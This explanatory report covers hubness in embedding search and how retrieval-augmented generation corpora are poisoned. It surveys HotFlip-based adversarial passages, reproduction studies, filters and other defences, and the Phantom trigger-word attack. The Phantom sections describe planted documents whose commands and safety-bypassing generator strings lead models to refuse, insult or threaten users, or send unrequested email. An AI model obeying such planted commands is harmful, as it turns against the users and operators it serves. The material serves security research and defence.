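# Phantom attacks and hub documents: how one poisoned chunk can be retrieved for many unrelated queries

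## How embedding search works and why some documents come up too often

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model relevant passages from a collection of documents before it answers a question. A search step picks those passages, usually by comparing lists of numbers that represent the question and each passage. Companies use RAG to build assistants that answer questions from their own manuals, contracts and support pages, which were not in the model's training data.

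In embedding search, a few items appear among the best matches for far more queries than their content would justify, while many items never appear at all. Researchers call this statistical tendency hubness and the over-popular items hubs. Hubs form naturally, but an attacker can also try to create one by planting a single document that the search passes to the language model for many unrelated questions. Experiments are needed to tell whether one document can do this in a collection of hundreds of thousands, and their results are hard to interpret without knowing how the search ranks documents and how hubs form on their own.

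### One question on its way through a RAG system

Before an employee asks a company assistant how long parental leave lasts, software has already cut the company's documents into chunks (or passages), the units that it stores and searches. A chunk is typically 100 to 1,000 tokens long (Lopez Fune, 2026, *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*), where a token is a word or a fragment of one. *RAGRouter-Bench* (2026), which compares RAG designs, uses 512-token chunks that each share 100 tokens with the previous one, so a sentence at a boundary usually appears whole in one of the two. With these settings, 94 legal contracts become 11,632 chunks and one medical textbook becomes 538. All the chunks together are called the corpus.

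An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Each list corresponds to an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, commonly 384 to 3,072 in total. The model is trained to give similar arrows to texts with similar meanings, so a sentence about a cat asleep on a sofa is placed near one about a dog on a couch and far from one about the stock market.

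The employee's question goes through the same model, and the software compares its embedding q with the embedding x of every chunk. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

q · x = q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + … + qₘxₘ

The dot product of a query embedding q and a document embedding x is large when the two point in similar directions, and it grows further if either embedding is longer. Cosine similarity, cos(q, x) = (q · x) / (|q| |x|), divides out the lengths, so it depends only on direction and ranges from −1 to 1. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1, which makes the two measures equal.

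The top-k are the k chunks with the highest similarity to the query. *HypRAG* (Madhu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses k = 5 in its RAG tests. The prompt contains the five passages in order of score, then the question, with an instruction to answer from that context. No other chunk in the corpus reaches the language model, so a planted chunk has no influence unless it gets into the top-k.

### Counting how often a chunk comes up

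The k-occurrence of a chunk x, written Nₖ(x), is the number of queries that have x in their top k results. The hub rate is Nₖ(x) divided by the number of queries. In an invented example, the company's corpus has six chunks, five employees ask one question each, and k is 2. Bold marks each query's top two chunks.

| Chunk | Leave query | Expenses query | Laptop query | Parking query | Travel query | N₂ | Hub rate |
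|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental leave | **0.82** | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 1 | 20% |
| Expenses | 0.43 | **0.80** | 0.39 | 0.36 | **0.71** | 2 | 40% |
| General notices | **0.61** | **0.63** | **0.58** | **0.60** | **0.62** | 5 | 100% |
| Laptop repair | 0.33 | 0.37 | **0.79** | 0.42 | 0.35 | 1 | 20% |
| Parking | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.40 | **0.77** | 0.47 | 1 | 20% |
| Canteen | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0 | 0% |

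The general notices are a hub because they are the second-best match for every query. At k = 1, no query would retrieve them. The canteen chunk is an anti-hub because no query retrieves it.

Every query retrieves exactly k chunks, so the counts always add up to k times the number of queries, here 10. A hub can therefore appear more often only if other chunks appear less often. The average hub rate is k divided by the number of chunks in the corpus. With 100,000 chunks and k = 10, that is 0.01%, or one query in 10,000.

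To describe a whole corpus with one number, researchers use the skewness of the counts:

S = average of ((Nₖ(x) − μ) / σ)³

where μ is the mean of the counts and σ their standard deviation. Symmetric counts give zero, and a long tail of over-popular items pushes the value up. In the example μ is 1.67, σ is 1.60 and S is about 1.3.

There is no agreed cut-off between a hub and a popular item. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) looked for hubs inside language models and set the threshold at ten times the count an item would have if neighbourhoods were symmetric. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, count the most-retrieved 1% of a corpus as hubs. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), which describes a scanner for planted hubs, gives hub rates of 20 to 50% or more, a much higher threshold.

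### Why some points become hubs

*Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) gives the standard account of hubs. Earlier work in music retrieval, speech recognition and fingerprint matching had found them but not explained them. The paper uses a single set of points with no separate queries, so its Nₖ(x) counts how many other points have x among their k nearest neighbours.

In an experiment with 10,000 random points, researchers counted how often each point appeared among the five nearest neighbours of other points, measured by Euclidean distance. As the number of dimensions rose from 3 to 20 to 100, the skewness of these counts rose from 0.12 to 1.54 to 5.45 for uniformly distributed coordinates and from 0.12 to 2.06 to 19.21 for normally distributed ones. For uniform points in three dimensions, the count was almost unrelated to a point's distance from the mean of the data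 (rank correlation −0.02). In 100 dimensions the correlation was −0.87, so points closer to the mean tended to have higher counts.

In any number of dimensions, a point near the centre is on average slightly closer to the other points than a point farther out is. In three dimensions this hardly matters, because a point's nearest neighbours are the ones right beside it. In hundreds of dimensions, random points have no neighbours that close. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 distances between normally distributed points. In 300 dimensions, most are around 25 and none is below 20. When all distances are nearly equal, a central point's small advantage is enough to make it a nearest neighbour of many other points. Radovanović and colleagues proved for normal data that, past some dimension, this advantage keeps growing as dimensions are added.

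Across 50 real data sets, skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions but 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the data vary in. An embedding with 3,072 entries may therefore be no more prone to hubs than one with 768 if the extra entries mostly repeat information in the others. Real data also form clusters, and hubs tended to sit near the centre of their own cluster more than near the centre of the whole data set. Clusters in a text corpus roughly correspond to topics, so many natural hubs probably come up often within one subject.

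Lopez Fune repeated the exercise with 2 to 10,000 dimensions, a range that covers today's embedding models, and found that skewness rises with dimension for every kind of random data tested. The experiment used 500 synthetic points and no text, so it confirms the tendency but doesn't show how strong it is in a real corpus.

One exception in the 2010 experiments was normally distributed data, which produced no marked hubs under cosine similarity. Such data spread evenly in all directions around the origin, and cosine similarity depends only on direction, so no point is more central than any other. Text embeddings instead tend to point in similar directions, a property known as anisotropy. If embeddings were arrows from the centre of the Earth, anisotropic ones would come out on a single continent rather than all over the globe. Two unrelated texts therefore still have a fairly high cosine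 similarity, and a text whose arrow comes out in the middle of the continent is moderately similar to all the others.

Pathak and Sharma measured this for five embedding models by comparing the average query embedding of each topic with the average over all queries. The cosine between the two ranged from 0.47 to 0.96, where 1 would mean every topic's average points the same way. To be retrieved, a central chunk must still beat the k-th best match for each query, and a larger corpus usually contains better matches. In the tests of *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), a vector at the exact centre of a database lost much of its advantage as the database grew from 100 to 100,000 vectors.

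Crowding also produces anti-hubs. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (Ashrafi and Roth, 2026) gives the example of a search for film noir in a collection full of generic crime films, where nearby crime films fill the top-k. In their model, the chance that the right document is the nearest one is about exp(−λV), where λ is the density of documents around the query and V is the volume of the ball that reaches from the query to the right document. Doubling the density squares the probability, so 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 0.1 becomes 0.01. The formula assumes that documents scatter at random around the query. Real documents do not, and Ashrafi and Roth expect clustering to make the probability collapse sooner.

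### How marked natural hubs are in text search today

Madhu and colleagues measured hubness on 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a public collection of web passages and real search queries, with 6,980 queries and k = 10. They were studying pooling, the step that combines an embedding model's vectors for each token into a single vector for the passage. CLS pooling keeps only the vector of a special marker token, and mean pooling averages all the token vectors. Their own method, the Outward Einstein Midpoint, is a weighted average that gives more weight to tokens far from the origin in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry with more room towards its edge.

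| Model | Pooling | Skewness of N₁₀ | Passages never retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | CLS | 141.4 | 97.45% |
| Ordinary (Euclidean) | Mean | 71.3 | 74.30% |
| Hyperbolic | Outward Einstein Midpoint | 17.0 | 61.60% |

The right-hand column has a limit, because 6,980 queries with ten places each can retrieve at most 69,800 different passages, which leaves at least 30.2% unretrieved. If every query drew its ten passages at random, about half would go unretrieved and the skewness would be about 1.2. The best row is not far from chance in coverage but well above it in skewness. In the worst row, some 2,550 passages fill all the places, and the skewness implies that a handful of them have counts far above the others. For comparison, the skewness would be 141 if five passages shared one high count and all the others had zero.

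The paper attributes the improvement to its pooling method, arguing that plain averaging pulls passages towards the centre, where hubs form. Only the two hyperbolic rows isolate the effect of pooling, because the mean-pooled model also differs in its geometry. The proof about averaging also doesn't cover CLS pooling, which did worst despite not averaging at all. The CLS variant is a poor model in general, scoring 49.3 on a standard embedding benchmark against 56.4 for the paper's method, so its figures show how bad hubness can get, not what to expect from a working system.

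Pathak and Sharma embedded 100,000 documents on finance, COVID-19, general science and nutrition with BGE-large, a widely used open model, and looked at natural hubs, the top 1%. The median hub appeared in the top ten results for 0.11% of the test queries, or about one in 900, and 99% of hubs appeared for 0.29% or fewer. The median is eleven times the average for a corpus of this size, but still a very small share of queries. A planted chunk that reached 20% of queries would be retrieved about 180 times as often as the median natural hub.

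It would be natural to suppose that these hubs are overview pages, relevant to a little of everything, like the general notices in the example. Pathak and Sharma tested 1,500 definitions and overviews from the same corpus, and their hub scores were indistinguishable from those of random documents. Being general in content and being central in the embedding space are apparently different things, and it is the second that the search rewards. (Natural hubs did resemble planted ones closely enough that the authors' test flagged 86% of them.)

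Some hubs do no harm. Nielsen and colleagues found that when a language model predicts the next word, the hubs are common words such as "the", and that one model, Pythia, was right more often when it predicted a hub (39%) than when it did not (28%). In document search, hubs can clearly make results worse. Madhu and colleagues describe a search for a feature of a Samsung television in which an embedding model called GTE returned passages on picture quality and antenna connections. They write that GTE returned the same generic documents for every query. That is hard to reconcile with their own averages for the same manual, where answers based on GTE's passages scored 0.69 out of 1 for relevance, the same as a rival model's.

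*Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) documents high hubness in sentence embeddings even from models trained on large amounts of data, although rescaling the finished embeddings reduced it. In *RAGRouter-Bench*, the legal corpus had high hubness, and plain embedding search got 54.9% of answers correct on it, against 72.2% for a method that also used a graph of linked facts. The benchmark's four corpora differ in many ways, so hubness is one of several plausible causes of this gap.

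### Who can add a chunk, and with what knowledge

Most RAG systems have several ways for an attacker to get a hub into the corpus. A crawler may collect pages from the open web, where anyone can publish. Employees and contractors save files to a shared drive or edit a wiki that the system indexes every night. Customers upload documents. Developers download a ready-made dataset and index it without reading it. In all these cases the attacker supplies only text, which the system splits into chunks and embeds. Pathak and Sharma assume this kind of attacker, who can add documents but cannot alter the embedding model, the other stored vectors or the search code.

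There are two kinds of hub. A text hub is real text that the embedding model has processed, while a vector hub exists only as numbers in the index. Making a vector hub takes write access to the vector database, which lets someone choose any point in the space, including points that no text would produce. A text hub has to be text that the model embeds in the right place, and it also has to survive processing. For example, a crafted passage that straddles a chunk boundary is split before it reaches the index. Experiments also differ in their poisoning rate, which is the number of injected items as a share of the corpus. One chunk among 100,000 is a rate of 0.001%.

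The attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the embedding model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes of wording move a passage's embedding in the desired direction. This is realistic for many systems, since anyone can download models such as BGE. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the parameters, as with the OpenAI embedding model in *RAGRouter-Bench*, which runs only on the company's servers. The attacker can still send texts to such a service and use the returned embeddings to decide which edits to keep, or write the passage using an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one.

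## Text passages written to match unseen queries: the 2023 corpus poisoning experiments

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tested how effectively a white-box attacker could plant new passages that a search would return for a broad range of questions, including questions the attacker had never seen. They called this attack corpus poisoning. It adds passages to the corpus without changing the embedding model. Earlier attacks had edited a passage to raise its rank for one query or a few.

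### How the attack writes a passage

The attack looks for the passage a with the highest average similarity to a set Q of training queries, which stand in for the questions that users will ask later:

a = argmax over a′ of (1/|Q|) Σ E_q(qᵢ) · E_p(a′)

E_q(qᵢ) is the embedding of query i, and E_p(a′) is the embedding of a candidate passage. Because the dot product is linear, the average of E_q(qᵢ) · E_p(a′) over the queries equals the dot product of E_p(a′) with the centroid of the query embeddings. The attack therefore pushes the passage's embedding in the direction of that centroid.

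The passage must consist of real tokens, so the attacker cannot simply choose the best point in the space. With 50 tokens and a vocabulary of about 30,000, there are some 10²²⁴ possible passages. To search them, the attack uses a version of HotFlip, a 2018 method for fooling text classifiers. It starts from a random passage in the corpus and repeats these steps 5,000 times:

1. Pick one of the 50 token positions at random, and a batch of 64 training queries.
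2. Compute the gradient of the similarity with respect to the embedding of the token at that position. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to this token embedding would raise the similarity fastest.
3. Score every token t′ in the vocabulary by e(t′) · gradient, where e(t′) is the token's own embedding. This takes a single matrix multiplication. Keep the 100 highest-scoring tokens.
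4. Put each of the 100 into the passage in turn, run the result through the embedding model and measure its real similarity to the batch. Use the best one.

The last step is necessary because the gradient is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a word is a large one. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, found that the gradient ranked the best replacement first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time.

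Questions about basketball, plant biology and song lyrics have embeddings that point in different directions, and a single passage's embedding can point in only one. To plant several passages, Zhong and colleagues first group the training queries with k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting points into k clusters around k centroids, and then write one passage for each cluster. Each passage has a narrower set of queries to match, and the attack counts as a success if a search returns any one of the passages.

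### One passage, then ten or fifty

The experiments used two corpora with public query sets. Natural Questions (NQ) has 2.7 million Wikipedia passages and 3,452 test queries, and MS MARCO has 8.8 million web passages and 6,980 test queries. The success rate is the share of test queries with at least one planted passage in the top 20 results. For a single passage, this is its hub rate at k = 20. For 50 passages, it is a joint rate, which could be 99% even if each passage reached only 2% of queries.

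The five embedding models were current in 2023. Contriever was trained on unlabelled text. Contriever-ms is the same model after further training on MS MARCO, which pairs questions with passages that answer them. The two DPR models and ANCE were also trained on such pairs. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Corpus | Passages planted | Contriever | Contriever-ms | ANCE | DPR-mul | DPR-nq |
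|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 1 | 84.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NQ | 10 | 98.1 | 52.5 | 14.7 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| NQ | 50 | 99.4 | 80.9 | 34.3 | 28.3 | 18.8 |
| MS MARCO | 1 | 75.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MS MARCO | 10 | 92.2 | 20.9 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| MS MARCO | 50 | 98.6 | 34.9 | 11.6 | 16.3 | 13.9 |

With Contriever, one poisoned passage among 2.7 million, a poisoning rate of about 0.00004%, was retrieved for 84% of the test queries. For comparison, Pathak and Sharma's median natural hub reached the top ten for 0.11% of queries. A single passage almost always failed against the other four models, but the success rate rose gradually as passages were added. With 500 passages on NQ, under 0.02% of the corpus, the attack succeeded on at least half of the test queries for every model.

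All these figures are for queries that the attack had not used. Zhong and colleagues give no success rate for the training queries, so the size of the drop from seen to unseen queries is unknown.

The attack was less effective against two other kinds of search. ColBERT stores one vector per token instead of one per passage, and a single planted passage was retrieved for only 0.1% of NQ queries. Fifty longer passages, of 250 tokens each, were retrieved for 20.1%. BM25, which scores passages by matching words, was unaffected (0%), and the best passage the attack could find for it was one word repeated 50 times.

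A hub made of random-looking words gives a language model little information, so the researchers also tested passages that open with a fixed sentence of misinformation and let the attack change only the rest. With Contriever on NQ, the success rate fell from 84.2% to 11.7% for one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% for ten. The lower rates are more relevant to an attacker who wants to spread a particular claim.

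### Questions from other subjects

For the out-of-domain tests, Zhong and colleagues built 50 passages for Contriever from the NQ training questions and planted them, unchanged, in corpora on other subjects. The attack succeeded on 94.1% of queries in FiQA (financial questions), 97.2% in Quora (questions from the site), 76.1% in SCIDOCS (scientific papers) and 69.6% in ArguAna (debate arguments). The rate may be lowest in ArguAna because its queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words, very unlike NQ's short questions. Competition from a large corpus cannot explain it, since ArguAna has only 8,674 passages.

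To test whether the passages succeeded only because some new questions resembled old ones, the group assigned each test query to the nearest NQ cluster and planted only the passage for that cluster. Success fell from 99.4% to 94.2% on NQ itself, but from 76.1% to 28.6% on SCIDOCS. Most of the SCIDOCS successes in the full test therefore depended on passages written for other clusters, so with Contriever, passages aimed at one cluster work partly as universal hubs.

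### Why Contriever was so easy

Contriever ranks passages by dot product and does not scale embeddings to length 1, so a passage with a very long embedding can score highly even if it points in only roughly the right direction. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, measured embedding lengths on ArguAna. Under Contriever, the average was 1.69 for normal passages and 8.51 for adversarial ones. At those lengths, an adversarial passage with a cosine of 0.16 ties with a relevant passage whose cosine is 0.8. Under Dragon+, a newer model that resisted the attack better, the averages were 65.65 and 70.87, so length gave adversarial passages almost no advantage.

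This suggests that capping the length of every stored embedding would be a simple defence. When Zhong and colleagues capped it at 1.75, the success rate of 50 passages on NQ fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the share of queries with a correct passage in the top 20 fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. Ranking by cosine similarity reduced the attack's success rate to 0.0% and top-20 accuracy to 49.8%. These tests appear to use passages written without the cap in mind, so an attacker who expected it might do better. Even so, the 84% success rate for one passage depends heavily on how Contriever scores passages, and it does not apply to the many systems that scale every embedding to length 1.

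### What the 2025 reproduction found

Li and colleagues reran the original code with five random seeds. On NQ, one passage was retrieved for 80.1% of queries with Contriever, close to the original 84.2%, and for 0 to 1% with the DPR models and ANCE, again a low rate. With Contriever-ms, however, one passage was retrieved for 48.4% of queries, compared with 0.5% in the 2023 paper. Li and colleagues suspected a typo in the original and wrote to ask, but got no reply. A single typo would not explain the whole difference, since their rates for 10 and 50 passages were also well above the published ones (84.0% against 52.5%, and 96.0% against 80.9%). If the new figures are right, training on question-passage pairs is not enough by itself to stop a single passage from becoming a hub.

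The MS MARCO results deserve less weight because they seem to come from 43 test queries, not the 6,980 described in the paper. The percentages from single runs are all multiples of 1/43 (95.3% is 41 out of 43).

The reproduction also changed three things:

- **Speed.** The original code needed about four hours on one graphics processor to write a passage. Using the centroid of each batch of queries as the target, in place of 64 separate queries, together with batch processing cut this to 15 minutes. Results for 10 and 50 passages were about as good or better. For one passage they became erratic: 73.1% on average with Contriever, with a standard deviation of 19.9 points across seeds.
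- **Black-box transfer.** They wrote passages using one model and planted them in a system that used another, for seven models. Most success rates were 0.0%. Zhong's group had found the same on a smaller scale, with under 0.5% between closely related models. An attacker who writes a passage on the wrong open model gains almost nothing from this method.
- **No knowledge of queries.** Real users' questions are hard to obtain, so they clustered the corpus itself and aimed each passage at the centroid of a cluster of documents. When they planted 0.01% of the corpus size, success exceeded 80% on both ArguAna and FiQA for Contriever and Contriever-ms. On ArguAna, 0.01% is about one passage; on FiQA it is about six. The two DPR models and Dragon+ were barely affected.

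The ArguAna result is the strongest sign that one text chunk can dominate retrieval even when the attacker has no sample of the queries. But ArguAna's corpus is about 300 times smaller than NQ's, and the result comes from the same easily attacked models.

### Newer embedding models

The models tested in 2023 are now old. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026), from the same Amsterdam group, ran the faster HotFlip attack on eight models, most of them built on large language models. Each attack planted 10 or 50 passages in a corpus of millions of passages. The rates below are for NQ, in per cent.

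| Model | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78.8 | 94.8 |
| BGE-M3 | 6.3 | 21.2 |
| Linq | 4.5 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The experiments did not test a single passage. One is unlikely to do better than ten, so the ten-passage results in the left-hand column are a rough ceiling on what this attack could achieve with one chunk. Results varied by dataset. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several passages, 50 passages succeeded on 55.0% of queries for BGE-M3 and 43.8% for Linq. The success rate against GTE was zero throughout, and outsiders cannot say why because its developers have not published the details of its training. The zero shows only that HotFlip found no passage that worked, not that none exists. The next section covers GASLITE, a stronger method for writing passages.

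On MS MARCO, models whose embeddings pointed in more similar directions were easier to poison (correlation 0.91). That fits the account of anisotropy and hubs in the previous section, although the correlation comes from seven models. Attacks again failed to transfer between models, with every success rate below 1%. The study did not test attackers who train a copy of a closed model and attack the copy, which could work much better than direct transfer.

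### Better ways to search

HotFlip is inefficient because it picks a position at random, so it may return to one where no replacement helps, and it misses good replacements elsewhere. Approximate greedy gradient descent, a 2024 method by Su and colleagues, uses the gradient at every position. For a 30-token passage, it takes the five best-scoring tokens for each position, tests all 150, and makes the best swap. If none helps, it tries the next five for each position. In a test on Contriever, its candidate set contained the best available swap more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for HotFlip's.

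With one passage on NQ, the new method raised success on ANCE from 65.7% to 80.9%, but on Contriever only from 91.1% to 92.5%. Success on DPR stayed low, at 2.2% and 6.9% for its two versions. Even random swaps, which use no gradient, reached 80.2% on Contriever.

These numbers are not comparable with the 2023 ones, because Su and colleagues searched a random sample of 10,000 passages rather than the full corpus. The same HotFlip attack on ANCE had succeeded on only 1.0% of queries among 2.7 million passages. Su and colleagues used shorter adversarial passages and fewer steps, which should have made the attack weaker, so the smaller corpus is probably the main reason for the jump to 65.7%. The success rate also depends on k. On ANCE, their passage was retrieved for 80.9% of queries at k = 20 and 49.6% at k = 5, a common setting in RAG, and it was the top result for only 16.4%.

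Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and Kanoulas (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, stopped swapping tokens altogether. They trained a reconstruction model that turns a document's token-level embeddings back into text, with about 99% of tokens correct. To attack a document, a small network then alters its embeddings under two competing goals:

L = L_MSE − min(L_CE, 5)

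L_MSE is the squared distance between the original and altered embeddings, and keeping it small makes the new text rank where the old one did. L_CE grows as the reconstructed words differ from the original ones, and capping it at 5 keeps it from outweighing L_MSE. The method produces a text with different words but nearly the same embedding, and it needs no queries.

On a model called SimLM it took about two minutes per document, roughly a quarter of the time of the fastest HotFlip version, and its texts transferred to other models better on most datasets. But on a set of web-search queries, 43% of its documents made the top ten, against 68% for HotFlip. It also has a narrower aim, because each text imitates one existing document, either the top result of some ranking or the document nearest the centre of a cluster. Its reach therefore depends on how popular that document already was.

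### Gibberish and the perplexity filter

The 2023 objective does not reward grammar or sense. HotFlip accepts any token that raises the similarity, so after 5,000 steps the starting passage has become a string of unrelated words and word fragments. Some are recognisable keywords. For example, a passage for basketball questions contained the names of a team and a player.

A language model can spot such text through its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts each token from the ones before:

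perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter scores every incoming passage and rejects those above a threshold. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, separated their passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) sets the threshold at 200, because HotFlip texts on MS MARCO had scored above 1,000. Su and colleagues concede that their passages are easy to filter out.

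Later attacks use text that passes the filter. The documents in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space* had an average perplexity of 189, compared with 6,033 for HotFlip's, but were still nonsense to a human reader. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) adds a perplexity limit to the attack's objective, for one target query at a time. In *Adversarial Decoding*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024) had a language model propose each next word and kept the continuations that scored best on both similarity to the target queries and readability. Their method works as a black-box attack.

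Zhang and colleagues also showed that poisoned text with low perplexity can still be detected. Their filter has GPT-4o rate each passage's readability from 0 to 5. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the fluent but meaningless texts from the older BEAST method, it wrongly rejected no legitimate documents, while a perplexity filter rejected 13.3%. Against their own readable documents, the readability filter would have rejected 63.3% of the legitimate ones.

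*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* describes another check, which hides the words that contribute most to a passage's similarity score and uses a language model to estimate how likely each one is in its place. The average probability was above 40% for clean documents and below 15% for poisoned ones. This method catches planted keywords in otherwise normal text, but it should be less effective against passages in which every word fits.

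Perplexity is now a weak signal for detecting carefully written poison. In *MIRAGE* (2025), a black-box attack that needs no knowledge of queries, the planted texts had the same perplexity as the clean corpus. GPT-4o mini classified them as safe, although it detected up to 100% of passages made by older corpus poisoning. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports that a perplexity filter scored 0.548 on NQ, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On financial text, the poisoned documents were more fluent than the real ones, so a filter that flagged documents with high perplexity missed all of them.

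## Phantom: one document retrieved only when a trigger word appears

Zhong and colleagues wrote their passages to match as many questions as possible. A year later, *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) described a narrower attack. The attacker picks a word that people often type, such as a brand name, and plants one document that the search should return for every question containing that word and for no others. Users type this trigger word without knowing that it matters. In the formal definition in *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025), the trigger words define a subset of all possible queries, and the attack is active only for queries in that subset.

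Like a universal hub, a Phantom document is meant to be retrieved for otherwise unrelated questions, but only those that contain its trigger word. If the trigger is "Netflix", the document should come up both when someone asks who founded Netflix and when someone asks how to cancel a Netflix subscription. It should not come up for a question about parental leave, whereas a universal hub should.

### Three parts of one document

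The document p consists of three strings joined end to end:

p = s_ret ⊕ s_gen ⊕ s_cmd

The retrieval string s_ret gets the document into the top-k. The command s_cmd is a plain-English instruction to the language model, for example to decline to answer. The generator string s_gen sits between them and is a run of odd-looking tokens that makes the model more likely to follow the command when its safety training would otherwise lead it to refuse.

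The attack finds s_gen by using the model's gradients to search for tokens that make a particular opening of the answer more probable. The method extends greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 technique for bypassing safety training, by changing several tokens per step instead of one. With Vicuna-7B, the attack succeeded on 81 to 89% of queries when s_gen came before the command and on only 40 to 48% when it came after. Some models followed the command without any s_gen.

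### The retrieval objective

The attacker collects one set of queries that contain the trigger, Q_in, and another set that do not, Q_out. The retrieval string should make the following quantity as small as possible, where a is the passage:

L(a) = (1/|Q_out|) Σ E_q(q) · E_p(a) − (1/|Q_in|) Σ E_q(q) · E_p(a)

The first sum is over queries without the trigger, and the second is over queries with it. Lowering L reduces the passage's average similarity to queries without the trigger and raises its similarity to queries with it. The token search again uses HotFlip.

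Because the dot product is linear, the formula simplifies to L(a) = −(c_in − c_out) · E_p(a), where c_in and c_out are the centroids of the two query sets. The 2023 attack pushed a passage towards the centroid of all queries, whereas Phantom pushes it along the difference between the two centroids. Taking the difference largely cancels any direction that all queries share. A universal hub relies on that shared direction, the anisotropy of the embedding space.

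A low average doesn't guarantee that the document won't be retrieved, because each search has its own entry score s(q), the similarity of the last document in the top-k. Chaudhari and colleagues state the exact condition. A trigger can work only if some embedding v exists with E_q(q) · v > s(q) for every query that contains the trigger and E_q(q) · v < s(q) for every query that does not. If s(q) were the same for all queries, a flat boundary would have to separate the two groups of query embeddings.

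Phantom tested 198 words from MS MARCO queries as triggers, taking 50 queries with each word and 50 without. A linear classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly for nearly every word, but this is weak evidence that a word is a good trigger, because 100 points in the 768 dimensions of Contriever's embeddings can almost always be separated. The distance between the two groups' centroids better predicted whether the attack would succeed, especially when it was very large or very small. The attack succeeded at most once for about half of the words, so the brand and celebrity names in the main experiments are probably better triggers than a word picked at random.

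### How often the search returned the document

The main tests used MS MARCO, which has more than 8 million passages, with k = 5. For each trigger, the group drew 25 test queries that naturally contained the word, and repeated the experiment three times. With Contriever, the planted document missed the top five for 0% of queries about Spotify, 2.7% for Netflix, 4.0% for LeBron James, 9.3% each for iPhone and Amazon, and 10.7% for Xbox. A single chunk among millions therefore had a hub rate of 89 to 100% on queries containing its trigger.

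Contriever was also the easiest model to poison in the 2023 experiments. The next table shows the percentage of trigger queries for which the document reached the top five under each of three embedding models.

| Embedding model | Xbox | Netflix | LeBron James |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 89.3 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| Contriever-ms | 52.0 | 60.0 | 93.3 |
| DPR | 63.3 | 70.7 | 38.0 |

The lower two rows are still far above the 2023 paper's results on MS MARCO, where one universal passage reached the top 20 for at most 2.4% of queries with these models. Queries that share a word lie closer together than queries in general, so one passage can be close to more of them. The Phantom passages were also longer, with 128 optimised tokens for Contriever-ms and 256 for DPR, compared with 50 in 2023. In a test with the Xbox trigger on Contriever, the share of queries for which the document missed the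 top five fell from 82.3% with 32 optimised tokens to 56% with 64, 4% with 128 and zero with 256.

A document that just repeated the trigger word in front of the command never reached the top five results for the triggers Xbox, Netflix or LeBron James.

Poisoned passages transferred poorly between embedding models. A passage written for Contriever appeared in the top five 16% of the time under Contriever-ms and never under DPR or ANCE. Passages transferred much better between corpora, and one written with MS MARCO queries reached the top five on Natural Questions every time. The attacker needs to know the embedding model but apparently not the documents the passage will compete with.

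All these retrieval figures are for queries that contain the trigger. The paper has no matching table for queries without it, so the evidence that the document isn't retrieved for those queries is weaker than the evidence that it is retrieved when the trigger appears.

### Five aims

The group tested commands with five aims: refusing to answer, giving a hostile opinion of the trigger, abusing the user, copying out the other retrieved passages, and sending an email nobody had requested. The table covers the first two, with Contriever as the embedding model and three triggers for each aim. Each figure is the percentage of trigger queries on which the model did what the attacker wanted.

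| Language model | Refusal, no attack | Refusal, with attack | Hostile opinion, with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 51–52 | 87–93 | 80–91 |
| Gemma-7B | 49–57 | 67–85 | 83–84 |
| Vicuna-7B | 13–33 | 88–100 | 81–89 |
| Llama3-8B | 7–19 | 75–93 | 85–96 |

The Gemma models refused about half of the questions even without the attack, so their refusal rates under attack have to be compared with that baseline. With Gemma-7B and the Spotify trigger, the attack raised refusals only from 57.3% to 66.7%. Hostile opinions never occurred without the attack, so those results are easier to attribute to it. Llama3-8B gave a hostile opinion on 96.0% of questions about LeBron James, exactly the share for which the search had returned the poisoned document.

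Abusive responses were harder to produce. The command alone never produced them, but with a longer generator string, Vicuna-7B insulted the user on 52% of queries and Llama3-8B threatened the user on 28%. Llama3-8B sent the unrequested email on 54.7% of queries with the command alone and on 64.0% with a generator string. Vicuna models copied much more of the retrieved text than Llama 3 or Gemma did.

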